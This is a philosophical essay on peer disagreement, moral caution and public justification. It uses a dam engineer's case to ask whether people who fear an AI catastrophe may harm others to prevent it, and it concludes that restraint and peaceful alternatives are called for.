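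Suppose the other nine engineers give weight to earlier dams of the same design, nearly all of which held, and the engineer ignores them because none stood on this kind of rock. She could then keep her 60% and grant that her colleagues' considerations support something more like 5%. Turnbull and Sampson think this concession expresses intellectual humility, and it does show that she has understood the objection. But she concedes nothing about the quality of her own judgement, so she gains no new reason to hold back. She can't make this concession if all ten engineers agree about what is relevant and disagree about how much it counts.

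### Plans to adopt and plans to carry out

Schoenfield has a better explanation of what is wrong with Aisha's confidence. She distinguishes how well things go if a person carries out a plan from how well they go if the person adopts it. A holiday on the moon would be more exciting than a camping trip, but someone who planned one would spend the holiday unhappy at home. The encyclopedia entry gives the more ordinary example of a person who needs to leave the house at 10:30 and always runs late, and who would do better to plan to leave at 10.

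The same goes for plans about what to believe. Suppose Aisha decides, while still on the ground, how she will respond if she finds herself at that altitude. One plan is to be 99% confident in whatever the readings really support, and the other is to be only 50% confident. One can compare the plans using a common measure of inaccuracy, the square of the difference between her credence in a claim and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false).

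| Plan | Average penalty if she carries it out | Average penalty to expect if she adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% confidence in what the readings support | about 0.01 | about 0.49 |
| 50% confidence either way | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The steadfast plan is far better if Aisha carries it out. But at that altitude she will misread the dials half the time, and then she will be 99% confident of a falsehood. The cautious plan guarantees her a mediocre score. Schoenfield proves that, on any measure in a standard family that includes this one, the best plan to adopt is to be as confident in one's conclusion as one expects to be reliable. If pilots at that height got the sum right 70% of the time, Aisha should plan to be 70% confident in her answer.

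Horowitz objects that if we judge plans by their results, we should also adopt a plan to eat a sandwich before reasoning, which is sensible advice but not a principle about evidence. This objection doesn't undermine a rule about injuring people, since rules of conduct can include practical precautions. She adds that the best plan may differ from person to person. That objection is more serious in the engineer's case, because the engineer may claim to be unlike the people for whom the rule makes sense.

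Schoenfield's argument concerns belief, and by itself it supports the indirect claim, because an engineer who followed the best plan to adopt would lower her estimate. But a defender of the direct claim can use the distinction differently. The engineer's belief might depend on the best plan to carry out, which could leave her at 60% if she has read the rock correctly, while what she may do to the operator might depend on the best rule to adopt for people in her position, many of whom will have misread the rock. Dissent could then remove her permission without changing her credence. This account still needs a reason for treating harm more strictly than belief, and the most plausible one is that another person would be harmed by her mistake.

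### A rule for the confident and opposed

In a hypothetical case, someone has to choose one rule in advance for a hundred people. Each of them will become confident that another person is about to cause a disaster, will have no way to stop it without doing harm, and will find that equally able judges disagree. One in five of them will be right.

If the rule lets all hundred people cause harm, 20 will prevent a disaster and 80 will injure someone who threatened nobody, whether each of them is 60% confident or 95%. A cautious rule spares the 80 innocent people but lets the 20 disasters happen. Ideally, only those who have read their evidence correctly would be permitted to cause harm. But all hundred believe that they have, so that rule would have the same result as permitting everyone. The person choosing the rule may therefore prefer the cautious one, even though the 20 who reasoned well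 would do better to act on their judgement.

Whether the cautious rule is preferable depends on more than the fraction who are right. If each disaster would drown a town of a thousand people, the cautious rule lets 20,000 people drown and saves 80 from injury. Someone who counted only lives would choose the permissive rule. The example favours caution only on the earlier assumption that a permission to injure a particular man requires good evidence that he is a threat, which a one in five chance does not provide.

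There is also the question of what the engineer may believe once she knows the fraction. If people who stay at 60% despite such dissent are right only 20% of the time, they are badly overconfident as a group. A calibrationist would tell her to drop to 20%, and the dissent would again have its effect by changing her belief. To preserve the direct claim, she has to treat the 20% as information about people like her and the 60% as her verdict on the rock.

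The fraction is invented, and nobody could supply a real one for AI, since there is no track record to take it from.

### Which group does the engineer belong to?

A steadfast philosopher will say that the reference class, the group from which the fraction comes, is arbitrary. The engineer is a confident person whom peers oppose, but suppose she also has twenty years' experience of this kind of rock and has checked her answer by a second method. Perhaps one in five confident people whom peers oppose are right, but half of engineers with her experience are right, as are most people who have checked their answer by a second method. No fact about the world determines which of these groups counts. And none of the fractions is based on the rock cores, which are the best evidence about this dam. Ignoring the cores would be like a doctor ignoring a patient's X-ray because she knows that one in five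 patients with a cough has pneumonia.

The X-ray comparison helps the engineer less than it seems to. All hundred people in the example have studied some evidence and found it convincing, so the one-in-five figure already takes that evidence into account, just as the share of patients with a worrying X-ray who turn out to be ill already takes the X-ray into account. It would be a mistake to count it again. The 80 who are wrong can also list special qualifications, as she can. They remember their years of experience and find their own readings convincing, just as a hypoxic pilot feels clear-headed.

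Narrowing the group helps if someone can tell who belongs in it without relying on the disputed reasoning. Suppose everyone repeats the calculation by a different method without seeing the earlier result, and 16 of the 20 who are right get the same answer again, as do 16 of the 80 who are wrong. Half of the 32 who pass are right. A rule for them alone would go wrong half the time instead of four times in five, which is a large improvement but still a poor basis for injuring people. Confidence in one's reading of the cores doesn't narrow the group, because everyone in it is confident. The steadfast objection is therefore a good reason to look for better tests, but it doesn't entitle the engineer to choose whichever group makes her look most reliable.

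She can also reply that her claim isn't false just because people who are wrong could say the same thing. A sober man can know that he is sober, even though a drunk man may insist that he is too. This is true, and it may be enough to justify her belief. But suppose nine friends who have watched the sober man all evening tell him that he is drunk. He may go on thinking that they are wrong, but he should still hand over the car keys. Most people would judge him harshly if he drove, even if a blood test later cleared him.

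This is perhaps the most natural example of dissent removing permission to act on a belief that the person still holds. It works partly because the man who hands over his keys only has to take a taxi home if his friends are mistaken. But if the engineer's colleagues are mistaken, people in the town drown, and a cautious rule would require her to let that happen even if she is one of the twenty who are right.

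## Does the risk of wronging someone call for more caution than belief does?

A person can be right about a danger and still be wrong about harming someone to prevent it. The dam case makes this hard to see because it stipulates that only the operator can work the gates and that nothing else can save the town, so the engineer has little to estimate except the dam. In a real dispute she would have to estimate those other things too, and she could be wrong about any of them.

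### Four estimates instead of one

Underwood (2019), in *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, separates the judgements soldiers must make before they kill someone in defence: whether the person is liable, whether killing him would help, and whether anything less harmful would do. Soldiers may be unsure about facts, such as how far killing someone would improve the chances of averting harm, and about moral questions, such as how to weigh grave harm to a few people against slighter harm to many.

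Suppose the dam stands in an ordinary valley, with a regulator, a local newspaper and a deputy who can also work the gates. The engineer might then make four estimates, each on the assumption that the conditions above it in the table hold. The figures are invented.

| Condition | Probability, given the conditions above it | Probability that all conditions so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| The dam will burst if the operator fills the reservoir | 0.6 | 60% |
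| The operator is then liable to defensive harm | 0.5 | 30% |
| Harming him would prevent the burst | 0.1 | 3% |
| Nothing milder would prevent it | 0.3 | 0.9% |

The 0.5 reflects the dispute among philosophers over whether a sincere and careful person can be liable. The 0.1 is low because the deputy would probably take over. Each estimate has to assume that the earlier conditions hold, because the conditions may be connected. For example, a dam weak enough to burst may show cracks that would persuade a regulator, so a milder measure is more likely to work when the danger is real.

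Even if she put each of the last three conditions at 90%, the chance that all four held would be only about 44%. To reach an even chance, she would have to put each of the three at about 94%. In the original dam case, the stipulations make the last two conditions certain, but the chance that all four hold is still only 30%.

The arguments for staying at 60% apply only to the first row. The engineer may have read the rock cores correctly when nine colleagues misread them, but the cores don't show whether the deputy would take over or the regulator would listen, and some of her colleagues may know more about that than she does. Engineers also have no special insight into whether a careful man can lose his right not to be harmed. Even if she proved that the dam would burst, the chance that all four conditions held would rise only from 0.9% to 1.5%.

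She could try to justify the injury as the lesser evil instead of relying on liability. That would remove the second row but still leave only 1.8%.

### Caution when holding back is plainly permissible

Matheson (2016), in *Moral Caution and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, proposes a principle that connects what a person should believe with what she may do. He calls it Moral Caution. It applies to someone who has considered whether an act is right, and it has two conditions:

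- On her evidence, she should either believe that the act is a serious moral wrong or suspend judgement about whether it is.
- She knows that not doing the act is morally permissible.

If she meets both conditions, she should not do it. She meets the first only if she has some positive reason to think that the act is seriously wrong, so Matheson does not presume that every act is wrong until someone shows otherwise.

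In Matheson's main example, some people are throwing things onto a bonfire for fun when a crate arrives labelled "living organisms". They can't tell whether it holds cacti, rabbits or a child, so they clearly should not throw it on the fire. If they open it and find diseased cacti that need burning, they may burn them, because they now know what the crate contains. Matheson adds that burning it unopened would have been wrong even if the disease spread while they were checking.

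Another case, from *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement*, resembles the dam case more closely because the doubt comes from a disagreement about a fact. Vlad is about to crush a car in a junkyard by remote control when his friend Lola screams that her daughter has climbed into it. Another friend, Marco, is quite sure she hasn't. Vlad should suspend judgement about whether the girl is there, and he knows he does no wrong by waiting. He must therefore wait, even if the car is empty. Someone with a second remote control who knew that the car was empty would be permitted to crush it.

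Matheson applies his argument mainly to eating meat when nobody needs it to survive. Able and well-informed people disagree about whether this is a serious wrong, so he thinks that anyone aware of their disagreement should suspend judgement. But hardly anyone thinks it wrong to refrain from eating meat. A few philosophers have argued against vegetarianism, but he doesn't think knowledge requires unanimity, so we can still know that refraining is permissible. He concludes that people shouldn't eat meat for pleasure, without needing to show that the vegetarians are right about animals.

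Matheson's principle does not settle, however, whether to continue animal research into cancer, because either choice may be seriously wrong. Experts also disagree about whether these experiments are wrong, but many of them think it would be seriously wrong to give the experiments up, because of the human lives they might save.

In the ordinary valley, the engineer meets both conditions. She estimates a 40% chance that the operator threatens nobody, and she has further doubts about liability, effectiveness and milder means. She also knows that she may go to the regulator instead of injuring him. The principle therefore forbids the injury. The operator arguably has a duty of caution too, since he resembles Vlad, but his failure to observe it would not by itself show that she may harm him.

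### What the dissenters add

This verdict barely depends on the nine colleagues. Matheson's principle calls for the same restraint from an engineer who has the same 40% doubt but whom nobody opposed. The principle therefore supports restraint but not the direct claim.

Dissent can still make a difference by changing the other estimates. Suppose both engineers are rationally 99% sure that the dam will burst, and both start out sure that the operator is liable and that nothing milder than injuring him would work. The unopposed engineer might be entitled to conclude that injuring him is not wrong. The other engineer's colleagues may tell her that the deputy would take over, that the regulator would listen, or that so careful a man cannot be liable. Her reading of the rock gives her no reason to discount their views on these points. She could therefore stay 99% sure about the dam and still have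 to suspend judgement about whether injuring the operator is wrong. Dissent would then remove her permission without changing her estimate of the danger, as the direct claim requires, but it would do so by changing her other beliefs.

Matheson doubts that steadfast views would help her much even with the first estimate, because he thinks appeals to self-trust or private evidence are unlikely to work against many opponents, especially those better placed to judge.

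In *Uncertain Bioethics*, Napier gives peers a more direct role. He argues that nobody should act on a belief that killing or harming someone is permissible if the belief is subject to what he calls epistemic diffidence. A belief is subject to it when three conditions hold. First, the belief is unstable, or the person has reason to distrust how things appear to her, like a factory visitor who learns that the parts on the assembly line look red because of red lighting. Second, her reasons for the belief do not outweigh how bad it would be to be wrong. Third, those reasons are not good enough to answer the peers who disagree.

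Napier illustrates the role of the stakes with two friends in a café, Arien and Irving, who see another customer absent-mindedly return a peanut brownie to the peanut-free basket. Arien, who merely dislikes peanuts, still takes a brownie from that basket, but Irving, who has a severe allergy, refuses. Both act sensibly on the same evidence. Ordinary decision theory explains this easily, since a mistake would be worse for Irving. But Napier thinks that high stakes can also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the risk, raise the standard of justification for acting, and make a belief easier for contrary evidence to undermine.

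If he is right about this last effect, an objection that hardly matters when the engineer is deciding whether to move her furniture may matter a great deal when she is deciding whether to injure a man. Napier describes two accounts of how the stakes limit action. On the first, a person doesn't know a claim if acting on it would be too risky. On the second, she may know it but still have a moral responsibility not to act on it. The second account provides the gap between belief and action that defenders of the direct claim need.

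The philosopher David Boonin objects that arguments from risk prove too much. Nobody can be completely certain that plants have no right to life, so a person who always played safe could never mow her lawn. Napier replies that how serious an error would be determines who has to make the case, and that a good enough case meets that burden, so nobody has to ignore her own reasons. Most people can make a good enough case for mowing the lawn. The engineer would find it much harder, because she has a 40% doubt of her own and cannot answer her colleagues merely by repeating the interpretation of the rock that they reject.

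Napier limits his argument to particular issues in medicine and research, including abortion, euthanasia and embryonic stem cells. He does not consider cases in which acting and refraining could be equally serious mistakes and the person is morally required to do one or the other. The engineer may face such a case, or a worse one, because a thousand people live below the dam.

Guerrero (2007), in *Don’t Know, Don’t Kill*, makes a similar argument about blame. In Guerrero's example, Douglas kills a pig to eat because he likes the taste. He has plenty of other food, and he has tried and failed to work out whether pigs have a moral status that would make this wrong. Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame even if pigs turn out to have no such status, because he knew he didn't know whether they did. On Guerrero's principle, a person is blameworthy for killing a living thing whose moral status she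 knows she is unsure about, unless she believes that something "of substantial moral significance" compels her to do it.

The doubt is about whether the operator has lost his protection against harm, not whether he has moral status. But it is natural to extend the principle to someone who knows that she doesn't know whether he has lost that protection.

Guerrero also argues that the more serious an act is, the more a person has to investigate before doing it. An ancient slaveholder who never asked whether slavery was wrong is to blame for his ignorance, but someone who never thought of slavery while listing wrongs for his own amusement may not be. By the same reasoning, even if studying the rock justifies the engineer in publishing a 60% estimate, it may not justify her in injuring anyone. Before doing that, she would also have to find out what the deputy and the regulator would do.

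### If holding back may also be wrong

The engineer will object that she has no safe option, because a town may drown if she holds back. If letting that happen might be a serious wrong, she does not meet Matheson's second condition, so his principle no longer forbids the injury. Guerrero's exception would cover her too, since a thousand lives are surely of substantial moral significance. Napier reports that Dan Moller, who also writes on moral risk, counts what would be lost by not acting among the things to weigh, and here that loss could be enormous.

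One reply is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Most people think that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient for organs that would save five others, even though the five will otherwise die. Similarly, if the engineer injures the operator and he is harmless, she has harmed an innocent man, whereas if she holds back and the dam bursts, she has failed to prevent a disaster that someone else caused. Her duty not to injure people may be much stricter than her duty to save them, so holding back could be permissible even when it turns out badly.

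This is a good reason for restraint, but it doesn't fully answer her objection. Scientists who gave up animal experiments would also only be allowing people to die of cancer, yet Matheson still counts it as disputed whether they may do so. Philosophers also disagree about whether the difference between doing and allowing matters morally, and by Matheson's own standard, this dispute makes it hard for the engineer to know that it does. Many people who accept the distinction still think someone who could easily save a thousand lives must do so.

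Giving more weight to harm that one does oneself isn't enough either. At 60%, the engineer expects 600 deaths if she holds back. For a 40% chance of wrongly injuring the operator to balance those deaths, she would have to count that injury as 1,500 times as bad as failing to prevent a death (0.4 × 1,500 = 600). People who believe in strict rights think that some ways of treating a person are off limits unless he is liable or the emergency is extreme, and they don't usually have such a ratio in mind.

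The engineer could also appeal to Underwood's account of killing under uncertainty. When harm is unavoidable, he thinks, soldiers should maximise the expectation that the people most responsible for the situation will bear it. Even slight responsibility can make someone liable to severe harm if every other way of distributing the harm is morally worse. The operator chose to fill the reservoir and the townspeople did nothing, so it seems better that he should suffer than that they should. But this reasoning applies only if someone must suffer. If the dam would hold, nobody has to, and the engineer would be creating a harm rather than shifting one from the innocent to the responsible.

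A better reply to the objection is that she can act without injuring anyone. Matheson's second condition requires only that she know of an available, permissible alternative. In the ordinary valley, she can publish her calculations, warn the town, refuse to take part in the filling and ask a court to stop it. Some people would condemn her if she stayed silent, but hardly anyone would say that she committed a serious wrong by doing all this and leaving the operator unharmed. She therefore knows that she has a permissible alternative, and Matheson's principle applies again. Guerrero's exception is harder to rule out, because it depends on what the person believes. A frightened person may sincerely believe that she has no alternative when she has several. Someone about to harm another person should surely have to show that nothing else will do.

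Going to court can be a permissible alternative for the engineer even if, as she may say, the court would probably refuse to help. If she gave evidence and lost, she might reasonably think the judge had made a terrible mistake, but few people would conclude that she then had a duty to assault the operator.

People who fear a catastrophe from AI have similar options. Refraining from violence is permissible even if none of these alternatives succeeds.

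The original dam case stipulates that no such alternative exists. Whether the engineer may then hold back is disputed, and Matheson's principle does not require her to. But it doesn't permit the injury either, because the principle does not apply when one of his conditions fails, just as it neither forbids nor permits cancer research. She would still need good enough evidence that the usual conditions for defensive harm hold.

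### People on whom moral progress depends

Matheson considers the objection that his principle would have held back moral reformers. He imagines a society where able and well-meaning experts are evenly divided over whether interracial marriage is a serious wrong. Nobody there thinks it wrong to stay single, so the principle seems to forbid an interracial couple from marrying, although their marriage would harm no one.

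Matheson replies that some of these people would not meet his second condition. If someone has good reason to believe that her society's moral progress depends on her defying accepted opinion, she may not know that conforming is permissible. He accepts that progress may sometimes need such "moral renegades", and that the call to progress may outweigh the call to caution.

A person convinced that AI will kill everyone might claim this role for herself. But the couple in Matheson's example only want to live in a way that others condemn, and both have agreed to it, whereas the operator has not agreed to be injured. The concession also requires good reason to think that progress depends on what this particular person does. The engineer in the ordinary valley has good reason to doubt that, since she gives harming the operator only a one in ten chance of working. She also disagrees with her colleagues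 mainly about a factual matter, the state of the rock. A reformer who sees that a common moral belief is mistaken may have grounds for ignoring those who share it, but a forecaster can't dismiss other people's forecasts on the same grounds.

In *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement*, Matheson gives two other answers. He could accept the result about marriage and say that people who live among confused experts have fewer permissible options, which is one reason to improve moral thinking. Or he could weaken the principle so that it applies only when holding back requires no significant moral sacrifice from the agent. Giving up a marriage is plainly such a sacrifice, so the couple would be free to marry. How the weaker principle would apply to the engineer is less clear. Most of the harm from holding back would fall on the town, but she could plausibly say that standing by while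 people drowned would require a serious moral sacrifice from her as well.

### Is uncertainty about morality even relevant?

*The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (Harman 2015) argues against the idea behind many principles of moral caution, which Harman calls Uncertaintism. This is the view that what a person should do, given their state of mind, depends partly on how confident they are in various moral claims. Harman prefers the view that it usually depends only on the person's beliefs about non-moral facts and on which moral theory is true.

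One of Harman's examples is Bob, who has taught his son to drive and has promised to teach his daughter Sue. Bob then hears some speeches against women driving and comes to think there is a 10% chance that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. He is still 90% sure that he ought to keep his promise, and that breaking it would be wrong, though less seriously wrong than teaching Sue would be if the speeches were right. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, an Uncertaintist has to say that Bob should refuse to avoid the risk. Harman thinks he should teach Sue. If he refuses, he knowingly treats her worse than his son because she is female, and she could rightly resent him for it.

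Harman's main argument is that if people should act on their moral confidence, then someone who is certain of a false moral view and does what it demands has acted as she should and deserves no blame. Harman thinks this is plainly wrong. She describes Max, who believes that loyalty to his Mafia family requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances, and Gail, who believes she must avenge a fellow gang member by killing someone who had nothing to do with the death. Both are sincere, and they may have thought about morality as much as most people do. Harman says they are still to blame because they know they are killing innocent people.

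She directs this argument at Guerrero as well. She also reports an objection from Brian Weatherson, who thinks such principles give implausible results when people are unsure what is in their own interests. He thinks moral uncertainty is more like uncertainty about one's interests than uncertainty about facts. Weatherson adds that the principles make a fetish of morality. A person who refrains only because an act might be "wrong" seems to care more about her own record than about whoever would be hurt.

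Sepielli (2017) replies in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* that the epistemic probability of moral claims matters, not how confident someone is in them. On this view, Max and Gail would have no excuse if their evidence gave little support to their views, however sure they were. Matheson's principle already works in much the same way, since it depends on what a person should believe about the act.

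But the engineer doesn't need to win this argument, because most of her uncertainty is about facts, and Harman accepts that factual risks call for caution. In Harman's version of the shooting-range case, the officer must not fire even though she thinks there is only a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. In the table of four estimates, only the 0.5 for liability is mainly a moral judgement. Harman would ignore the engineer's uncertainty about that and ask which theory of liability is true. The chance that all four conditions hold is then zero if a careful operator is not liable, and 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 1.8%, if he is. The engineer should also be able to answer Weatherson's complaint, since she can hold back out of concern for a man who may have done nothing to threaten anybody.

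Harman allows that a moral opinion can sometimes convey factual information. Suppose Betsy can press a red button but doesn't know what it does. An adviser tells her only that he is 90% sure that she is required to press it, though failing to press it would not be gravely wrong, and 10% sure that pressing it is gravely wrong. Betsy knows that they both have sound moral views, so she can infer that the button may well do something terrible, such as killing someone, and she should not press it. The engineer could learn from her colleagues in the same way. If one who shares her values tells her that injuring the operator would be wrong, he may have noticed something she hasn't, such as a safe way to lower the water.

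Harman's argument also applies to someone who harms another person for a cause. If Max and Gail are to blame despite their certainty, then a sincere conviction that morality demands violence does not excuse the violence.

### A small chance of saving billions

Someone might accept that the conditions that permit harming another person probably aren't all met and still think the stakes justify taking the chance. Even a one in a million chance of saving eight billion people is worth 8,000 lives on average, and it seems strange to say that one injury could outweigh this.

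But the calculation leaves out the chance that the injury makes the disaster more likely. Violence could discredit everyone who gives the same warning, make developers more secretive, or drive out the ones who worry most about safety. If it had a one in a million chance of preventing the catastrophe and a two in a million chance of causing one that would not otherwise have happened, 8,000 more people would die on average. The same eight billion lives are at stake in both cases, so we can't tell from the stakes which effect is larger. An injury could backfire even at the dam, because only the operator can work the gates. If the engineer injured him after the filling had begun, nobody could let the water out.

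Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to say which is greater. The engineer's special knowledge doesn't help, because the answer depends on how companies, governments and the public would respond. If people who understand such responses expect violence to backfire, she has no good reason to prefer her own guess.

The calculation also treats people's rights as amounts to add and subtract. Each of the eight billion people's risk of death would fall by at most one in a million, while one person would suffer a serious injury. No single person could claim a right to injure a stranger for so small a gain in safety, and it is doubtful that billions of people acquire that right by adding their gains together. The 8,000 expected deaths still matter, and a government should spend a great deal to prevent them, but spending public money is very different from injuring someone who has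 not lost his right against it.

Many people who believe in rights accept that a great enough catastrophe can override those rights. That exception is plausible only when there is strong evidence that harming someone would avert the catastrophe.

The calculation would also permit people to attack one another. Suppose one person thinks there is a small chance that AI will kill everyone, and another thinks there is a small chance that only AI can prevent a plague that would kill everyone. If a tiny chance of saving billions were enough, the first would be permitted to injure an AI developer, and the second to injure someone campaigning to slow AI development. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, also have reason to reject such a permission, because most people who acted on these fears would be mistaken, and their attacks would cause injuries and reprisals.

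These replies are weaker against the engineer in the original dam case. She puts the danger at 60%, not one in a million, and by stipulation, injuring the operator in time would stop the filling. Someone who thinks that a thousand lives can outweigh one man's right not to be injured could reasonably conclude that she may act. The remaining objection is that her permission would rest on an estimate that the operator and eight other competent engineers reject, and that he would suffer for her mistake if she were wrong.

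## Must the reasons for harming someone be acceptable to those who dissent?

The operator could complain that the engineer is making him suffer for an opinion he has examined and rejected. Political philosophers discuss a similar complaint against governments, which force people to obey laws based on beliefs that many of them don't share. According to theories of public justification, anyone who uses such power must be able to defend it with reasons that the people subject to it could reasonably accept. Those people need not actually accept the reasons, since an unreasonable person may reject a good argument.

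*Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* (Nagel 1987) is the most helpful source for a defender of the direct claim, because Nagel wants to limit how people act on a belief without weakening the belief itself. His main example is religion, where he looks for a reason to tolerate other faiths that devout people can accept without doubting their own.

### Nagel's argument for restraint

The argument begins with the difference between helping people and forcing them. A man who prays for his neighbour's soul gives her nothing to complain about, but if he makes her attend church, he owes her a justification. Nagel thinks coercion has to meet an especially strict standard of objectivity. The basis of this standard is ethical, since it comes from what people owe to those they coerce and not from a theory of knowledge.

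The man's faith may be reasonable by the ordinary standards for individual belief, but seen from outside, his believing something is very different from its being true. To justify force by the truth of his religion, he needs a way to tell truth from belief that doesn't already assume his religion. Without one, "I may force you because my religion is true" amounts to "I may force you because I believe in it". Nobody would grant others a general right to coerce them on that basis, so he can't claim such a right himself.

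Nagel calls this epistemological restraint and insists that it isn't scepticism. The man can keep his faith, and even think he knows it is true, but he can't use it to justify force. Similarly, some people who think abortion is wrong oppose banning it because they don't think their reasons justify using the state's power against those who disagree. They believe that abortion is wrong but refuse to accept that as a premise when justifying force.

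Nagel proposes two tests for beliefs that people may use to justify force. First, they must be willing to expose their reasons to criticism and able to share the basis for them, such as evidence, so that others can judge from the same position. Someone who reports a revelation fails this test, because the listener still hasn't had the revelation. Second, they must expect that if their opponents are wrong, the error has an explanation, such as bad data or a faulty inference, that doesn't merely repeat that the opponents deny the truth.

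### Does the argument cover disputes about facts?

Nagel thinks preventing harm to others is a clear ground for coercion, since nobody wants to be injured, robbed or killed. The engineer might say that preventing harm is all she is doing. But a Catholic who thinks that Protestant worship puts people in danger of eternal damnation could say the same about suppressing it. Nagel rejects this argument, even though everyone would want to avoid eternal torment if the danger were real. So there must be a public way to judge whether a terrible outcome will happen, as well as agreement that it would be terrible. Nagel says that without a public way to judge, even "historical or scientific" beliefs may count as merely someone's beliefs.

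He also looks for a description of the act that everyone involved can accept as true and value in the same way. In the religious case, he chooses "preventing them from practising their religion" over descriptions that mention salvation. One can look for a similar description of the injury to the operator.

| Description of the injury | Do the engineer and the operator both think it true? | Do they value it in the same way? |
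|---|---|---|
| Saving the town from a flood | No, he thinks the dam will hold | Yes |
| Preventing him from filling the reservoir | Yes | No, he thinks the valley needs the water |
| Injuring a man over a danger that one engineer puts at 60% and nine put at 5% | Yes | Perhaps |

Only the last description might satisfy both conditions, and it is the only one that mentions the dissent. Her colleagues' views could therefore affect how she should think of the injury even if her estimate stays at 60%. She might object that the description leaves out the state of the rock, which matters most to the town. But anything she adds about the rock beyond what they all accept will be her own disputed reading of it.

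But Nagel doesn't want to exclude ordinary factual disputes, and he thinks most of them pass his two tests. The engineer can show her colleagues the cores, and can reasonably expect any error of theirs to have an ordinary explanation, such as a wrong figure for the strength of the rock. Nagel accepts that reasonable people disagree about defence, health care and the environment, and that a majority may still impose its view. If every law had to rest on premises that nobody could reasonably reject, hardly any law would be legitimate.

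This is a problem for the direct claim, because Nagel's tests concern the kind of grounds a person has and depend very little on whether anyone actually disagrees. The engineer with nine dissenters and the engineer with none both pass if they rely on the cores, and both fail if they rely on a feel for the rock that they can't put into words. Dissent matters slightly to the requirement to explain other people's errors, since only the opposed engineer has nine errors to explain. If all she can say is that her colleagues don't see how weak the rock is, she is just repeating her own view. But Nagel doesn't require her to have a better explanation yet, only to believe that there is one.

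The engineer's feel for the rock might still help her defend her 60% estimate, but by Nagel's tests she can't use it to justify force.

Nagel is also closer to conciliationism than his remarks on religion suggest. He thinks a person can often believe something while granting that others could reasonably reject it on the same grounds. But he makes an exception for people "enough like me in whatever determines judgment". He can't reasonably believe a claim if they could reasonably disbelieve it. The nine engineers, with their similar training and the same evidence, seem to be people of this kind. His combination of firm belief and restraint therefore suits disagreements between citizens with very different backgrounds better than disagreements between equally qualified colleagues.

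The dispute about AI may be less public than the one about the dam. Nagel suggests in a footnote, without developing the idea, that restraint might also exclude disagreements that depend on exceptionally subtle reasoning whose results nobody can test in another way. This exclusion would probably cover long chains of argument about the goals of future AI systems, though not experiments on existing ones. It would also count against a developer who relied on equally subtle reasoning to assure the public that the danger was negligible.

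### Raz's objection and Nagel's change of mind

Althorpe (2019), in *The Burden of Total Experience and Epistemic Abstinence*, reports two related objections to Nagel. Joseph Raz argued that if a belief is justified for me, I must suppose that it would be justified for others too. Brian Barry argued that good epistemic reasons for not imposing a belief on someone may also be good reasons to have less confidence in it. On both objections, it seems incoherent to hold that a claim is true and then treat it as just one's opinion. The engineer would be saying that the dam will probably burst while treating this as only something she thinks when she deals with the operator. If she has good enough reason to believe it, it is unclear why she should ignore it when people's lives depend on it.

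The objection is convincing if restraint requires the engineer to have two attitudes to the same claim, one in private and one when dealing with the operator. It is much weaker against a moral rule about which beliefs she may use to justify force, like the rule that a judge may not convict someone based on what the judge personally saw. A defender of the direct claim therefore needs a moral reason to set aside the engineer's 60%, and can't rely on a supposed difference between what is true for her and what is true for the operator.

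Althorpe tries to keep an epistemic reason for restraint while avoiding Raz's objection. He imagines two people who agree on all the relevant statistics but disagree about whether fighting poverty or protecting the environment should come first. One grew up poor and the other spent weekends camping. Neither can fully convey how these experiences shaped their values, so each can remain confident and still see why the other isn't persuaded. Althorpe contrasts this with two meteorologists who disagree about Sunday's weather because the data are messy. He concedes that firmness may be inappropriate in such a dispute. The dispute about the dam is much more like the meteorologists' than the one about poverty, so his defence of combining confidence with restraint doesn't apply to the engineer.

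Nagel also changed his mind. According to Price's *Epistemological Restraint—Revisited* (2000), he came to reject the epistemological argument, partly because of the asymmetry it presupposes. Price tries to rescue the argument by showing that this asymmetry is coherent. Nagel's later writing still supports toleration, but on more openly moral grounds. In his London Review of Books review of Raz's *Ethics in the Public Domain*, he bases toleration on a duty to respect other people as autonomous equals, and again denies that it depends on scepticism.

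One might apply a test from Nagel's 1991 book on equality and political legitimacy to the dam. As Cohen (1993) explains in *Equality and Partiality*, a political system is legitimate if it rests on principles that nobody could reasonably reject if they were looking for principles that people with the same aim could agree on. Nagel compares individuals' complaints in pairs rather than adding them up. So one would weigh the operator's complaint about being injured against the complaint of a single resident who might drown, not against the combined complaints of the whole town.

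At 60%, the resident's complaint looks stronger, because a 60% chance of drowning is worse than most injuries. At 5%, this is much less clear, especially if the resident also needs the water. The engineer cannot use the test to choose between the two figures. If she uses 60% because that is what she believes, the operator can complain that she has settled the matter by using the estimate he rejects. Nagel's old problem therefore arises again, even on his new moral basis.

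### Theories of disagreement as a basis for restraint

Edenberg (2025), in *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, describes attempts to derive public justification from theories about peer disagreement. These attempts concern citizens who disagree about religion or the good life but must agree on fair terms for living together, a problem John Rawls made central to political philosophy. Rawls thought citizens should justify basic laws to one another with reasons they can share, and leave out their other beliefs.

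R.J. Leland and Han van Wietmarschen explain this restraint by intellectual modesty. Citizens should recognise that even the best reasoners disagree about such matters, and so should not use their own view to justify coercing others. Van Wietmarschen later argued that this raises a problem if conciliationism is true, because a citizen would then lose her justification either for her religious belief or for thinking that her peers reject it. In much the same way, the engineer would have to either lower her confidence from 60% or stop regarding the nine as peers, so she could not rationally stay at 60% despite the dissent of her peers.

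Fabienne Peter starts from a steadfast view instead. She holds that peers can be justified in holding incompatible beliefs because they often can't identify or share all the evidence behind them. She infers that people should be cautious about the authority of their own deepest convictions and accept that others will live by different ones.

This is more useful to a defender of the direct claim, because it gives dissent a role that doesn't depend on changing the engineer's credence. Her grounds for putting the risk at 60% may be good even if she can't fully communicate them. If she has shown her colleagues everything she can and they still put the risk at 5%, their dissent is evidence that she can't convince others, whether or not her case is sound. An engineer whom nobody opposed would have no such evidence. But a simpler explanation for why nine competent people were unconvinced is that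 she misread the rock. She would have to rule that out to some extent before treating the problem as one of communication alone.

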